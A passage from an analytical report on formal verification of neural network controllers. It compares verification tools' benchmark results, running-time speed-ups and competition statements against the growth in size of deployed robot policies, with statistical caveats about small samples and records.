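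Some progress doesn't show up in the size measures. JuliaReach has never verified docking from the full initial set, but the part it can verify has grown. In 2022 its developers proved the property for a position range of 2 and a velocity range of 0.02. By 2024 these ranges were 36 and 0.28, or 18 and 14 times as wide, for the same network and plant. On the quadrotor, JuliaReach's proof still covers the same small initial set as in 2022. The published sets may reflect what the developers tried rather than what the tool could have verified, so neither series measures capability precisely.

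### What a fit to so few values can show

Two data points give a growth factor but no margin of error, because a constant-growth curve always fits them exactly. Vision-language-action models have six confirmed sizes between December 2022 and March 2025, which is enough for a regression. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the sizes gives an annual growth factor of 2.9. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 89, so the data are compatible with either rapid shrinkage or rapid growth. Without RT-1, the first model in the series, the estimate drops to 0.19.

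The interval is probably too narrow as well. The usual formula assumes models scatter independently around a steady trend, but developers react to each other's results and often start from the same pretrained models.

Records have a further problem. A record never falls, so its growth factor cannot be below 1, and it tends to rise with the number of attempts even if nobody gets better. Suppose the best verified loop of each year were a random draw from an unchanging range of sizes. The chance that the draw in year n beats all earlier ones is 1/n. Over eight years one would expect

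1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8 ≈ 2.7

records, including the first. Two new records in eight years would therefore be no evidence of progress. A run of several records, each far above the last and on comparable problems, would be.

These small samples can rule out some claims, but neither series supports a forecast. The verified parameter record did not double every year between 2022 and 2026, or it would have reached about 333,000. The size of the largest confirmed vision-language-action model did not keep growing at its early rate after July 2023. Any date calculated from these series for the gap to close would depend mostly on the choice of endpoints.

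### How much size a faster tool can buy

Running times give more data points than records do, and many have improved. To compare them with the growth of policies, one has to convert speed into size. If each additional state variable multiplies the cost by c, a speed-up of s pays for

ln s / ln c

additional variables. Wei and colleagues' times for six and eight state variables imply that c is about 8. At that cost, JuliaReach's 3.5-fold speed-up on TORA's ReLU controller buys ln 3.5 / ln 8 = 0.6 of a state variable.

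The largest speed-up by one tool on an unchanged benchmark was on the quadrotor. CORA took 3,942 seconds in 2022 and 33 in 2026, a 118-fold speed-up that would allow 2.3 more state variables. At that pace, going from 12 state variables to ANYmal's 36 would take 42 years. The fastest proof by any tool improved less, from POLAR's 647 seconds to CORA's 33, which would allow only 1.4 more variables in four years.

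CORA ran on its developers' own computer in 2022 and on the competition server in 2026, but hardware is unlikely to explain the quadrotor speed-up, because CORA's times on the unicycle and attitude control rose over the same period, from 3.9 to 8.0 seconds and from 1.6 to 5.2 seconds. A more likely cause is the method its developers chose in 2022, which enclosed the quadrotor controller's first nonlinear layer with quadratic polynomials and was precise but slow. CORA also verified the cruise controller, the three TORA instances, the unicycle and attitude control in both years, and its geometric mean speed-up on those six was only 1.1. The factor of 118 is therefore an outlier and would greatly overstate the general rate of progress.

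The assumption about cost matters even more than the choice of speed-up, as the following comparison shows.

| How the cost grows | A speed-up of 3.5 buys | A speed-up of 118 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each additional unstable neuron | 1.8 neurons | 6.9 neurons |
| Multiplies by 8 with each state variable | 0.6 variables | 2.3 variables |
| With the cube of the state dimension | 12 → 18 variables | 12 → 59 variables |
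| In proportion to the number of parameters | 3.5 times as many | 118 times as many |

Under the cubic rule, CORA's speed-up on the quadrotor would already be enough for a plant with more state variables than ANYmal. This is conceivable, since Sasaki and colleagues point out that many operations on CORA's polynomial zonotopes take polynomial time. Computation grows exponentially mainly when a tool has to split the set of states along many axes.

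CORA finishes the calculation on the docking benchmark, but its bounds are too loose to prove the property. If a larger plant makes the bounds looser, the tool must split the set or use a more precise representation, and the favourable rule for how computing time grows no longer applies. Finding out which rule holds would require times for a family of problems that differ only in size, and a time for one benchmark is not enough.

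CLIPPER illustrates how verification can get faster without extending to larger plants. Akinwande and colleagues found it 3.5 to 1,000 times as fast as OvertPoly and OVERTVerify. If each added state variable multiplies the running time by 8, a 1,000-fold speedup would allow 3.3 more state variables. But the largest plants CLIPPER has certified have six, no more than the cruise-control plant, which both older solvers can verify. Its greatest advantage over them is that it accepts more kinds of activation function.

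### What researchers say about the trend

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the competition's results "significantly outperform those of any previous year". They cited a success rate that rose from 60 percent in 2021 to 75 percent in 2022, although the competition had added three benchmarks. This is substantial progress in the share of problems solved, but it does not measure their size. The success rate also cannot exceed 100 percent, so converting it into a growth factor and comparing that with the growth of policies would be meaningless.

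The four tools solved 31 of 40 cases in 2022, counting by benchmark. In about 13 of these, the developers showed that the controller breaks its specification. Two tools that joined that year, CORA and POLAR, also contributed to the improvement. Together they solved 17 of their 20 cases, while JuliaReach and NNV solved 14 of 20.

The organisers have changed benchmarks since 2022, which makes later counts hard to compare with that year's. In 2022, all four tools found violations of the single-pendulum specification, which allowed the pendulum's starting angle to be as high as 1.2. The current version limits that angle to 1.175, and three tools now prove it safe. The change made the benchmark more demanding because tools must now find a proof rather than a quick counterexample, but a chart of verified loops would show it as an advance in verification.

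General statements of progress in these reports deserve some caution. The 2022 report described the competition as having "the best verification results thus far". Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the same words in 2025, when the benchmarks were the same as the year before and the returning tools had verified just one more instance. The claim was true both times, but the improvement was large in 2022 and tiny in 2025.

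In 2026 Sasaki and colleagues called the outcomes "essentially unchanged" from 2025, which agrees with the flat records. Akinwande and colleagues go further, writing that scalability "remains the central obstacle". They have a reason to stress this problem because they are presenting a more scalable tool, but their own results support the judgement. CLIPPER could not verify the 12-state quadrotor or the docking controller in discrete time.

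These statements are compatible. Tools solved a larger share of a fixed range of problems until they had solved most of the provable ones, and some tools became much faster, but neither change required the largest verified loop to grow.

No one appears to have published an estimate of how fast the gap between verified and deployed neural controllers is changing. The competition's organisers compare solved instances and running times from year to year, and robotics papers compare policy sizes. To put both on one scale, researchers would need a series of progressively larger benchmarks, and parameter counts for the same kind of robot over several years.
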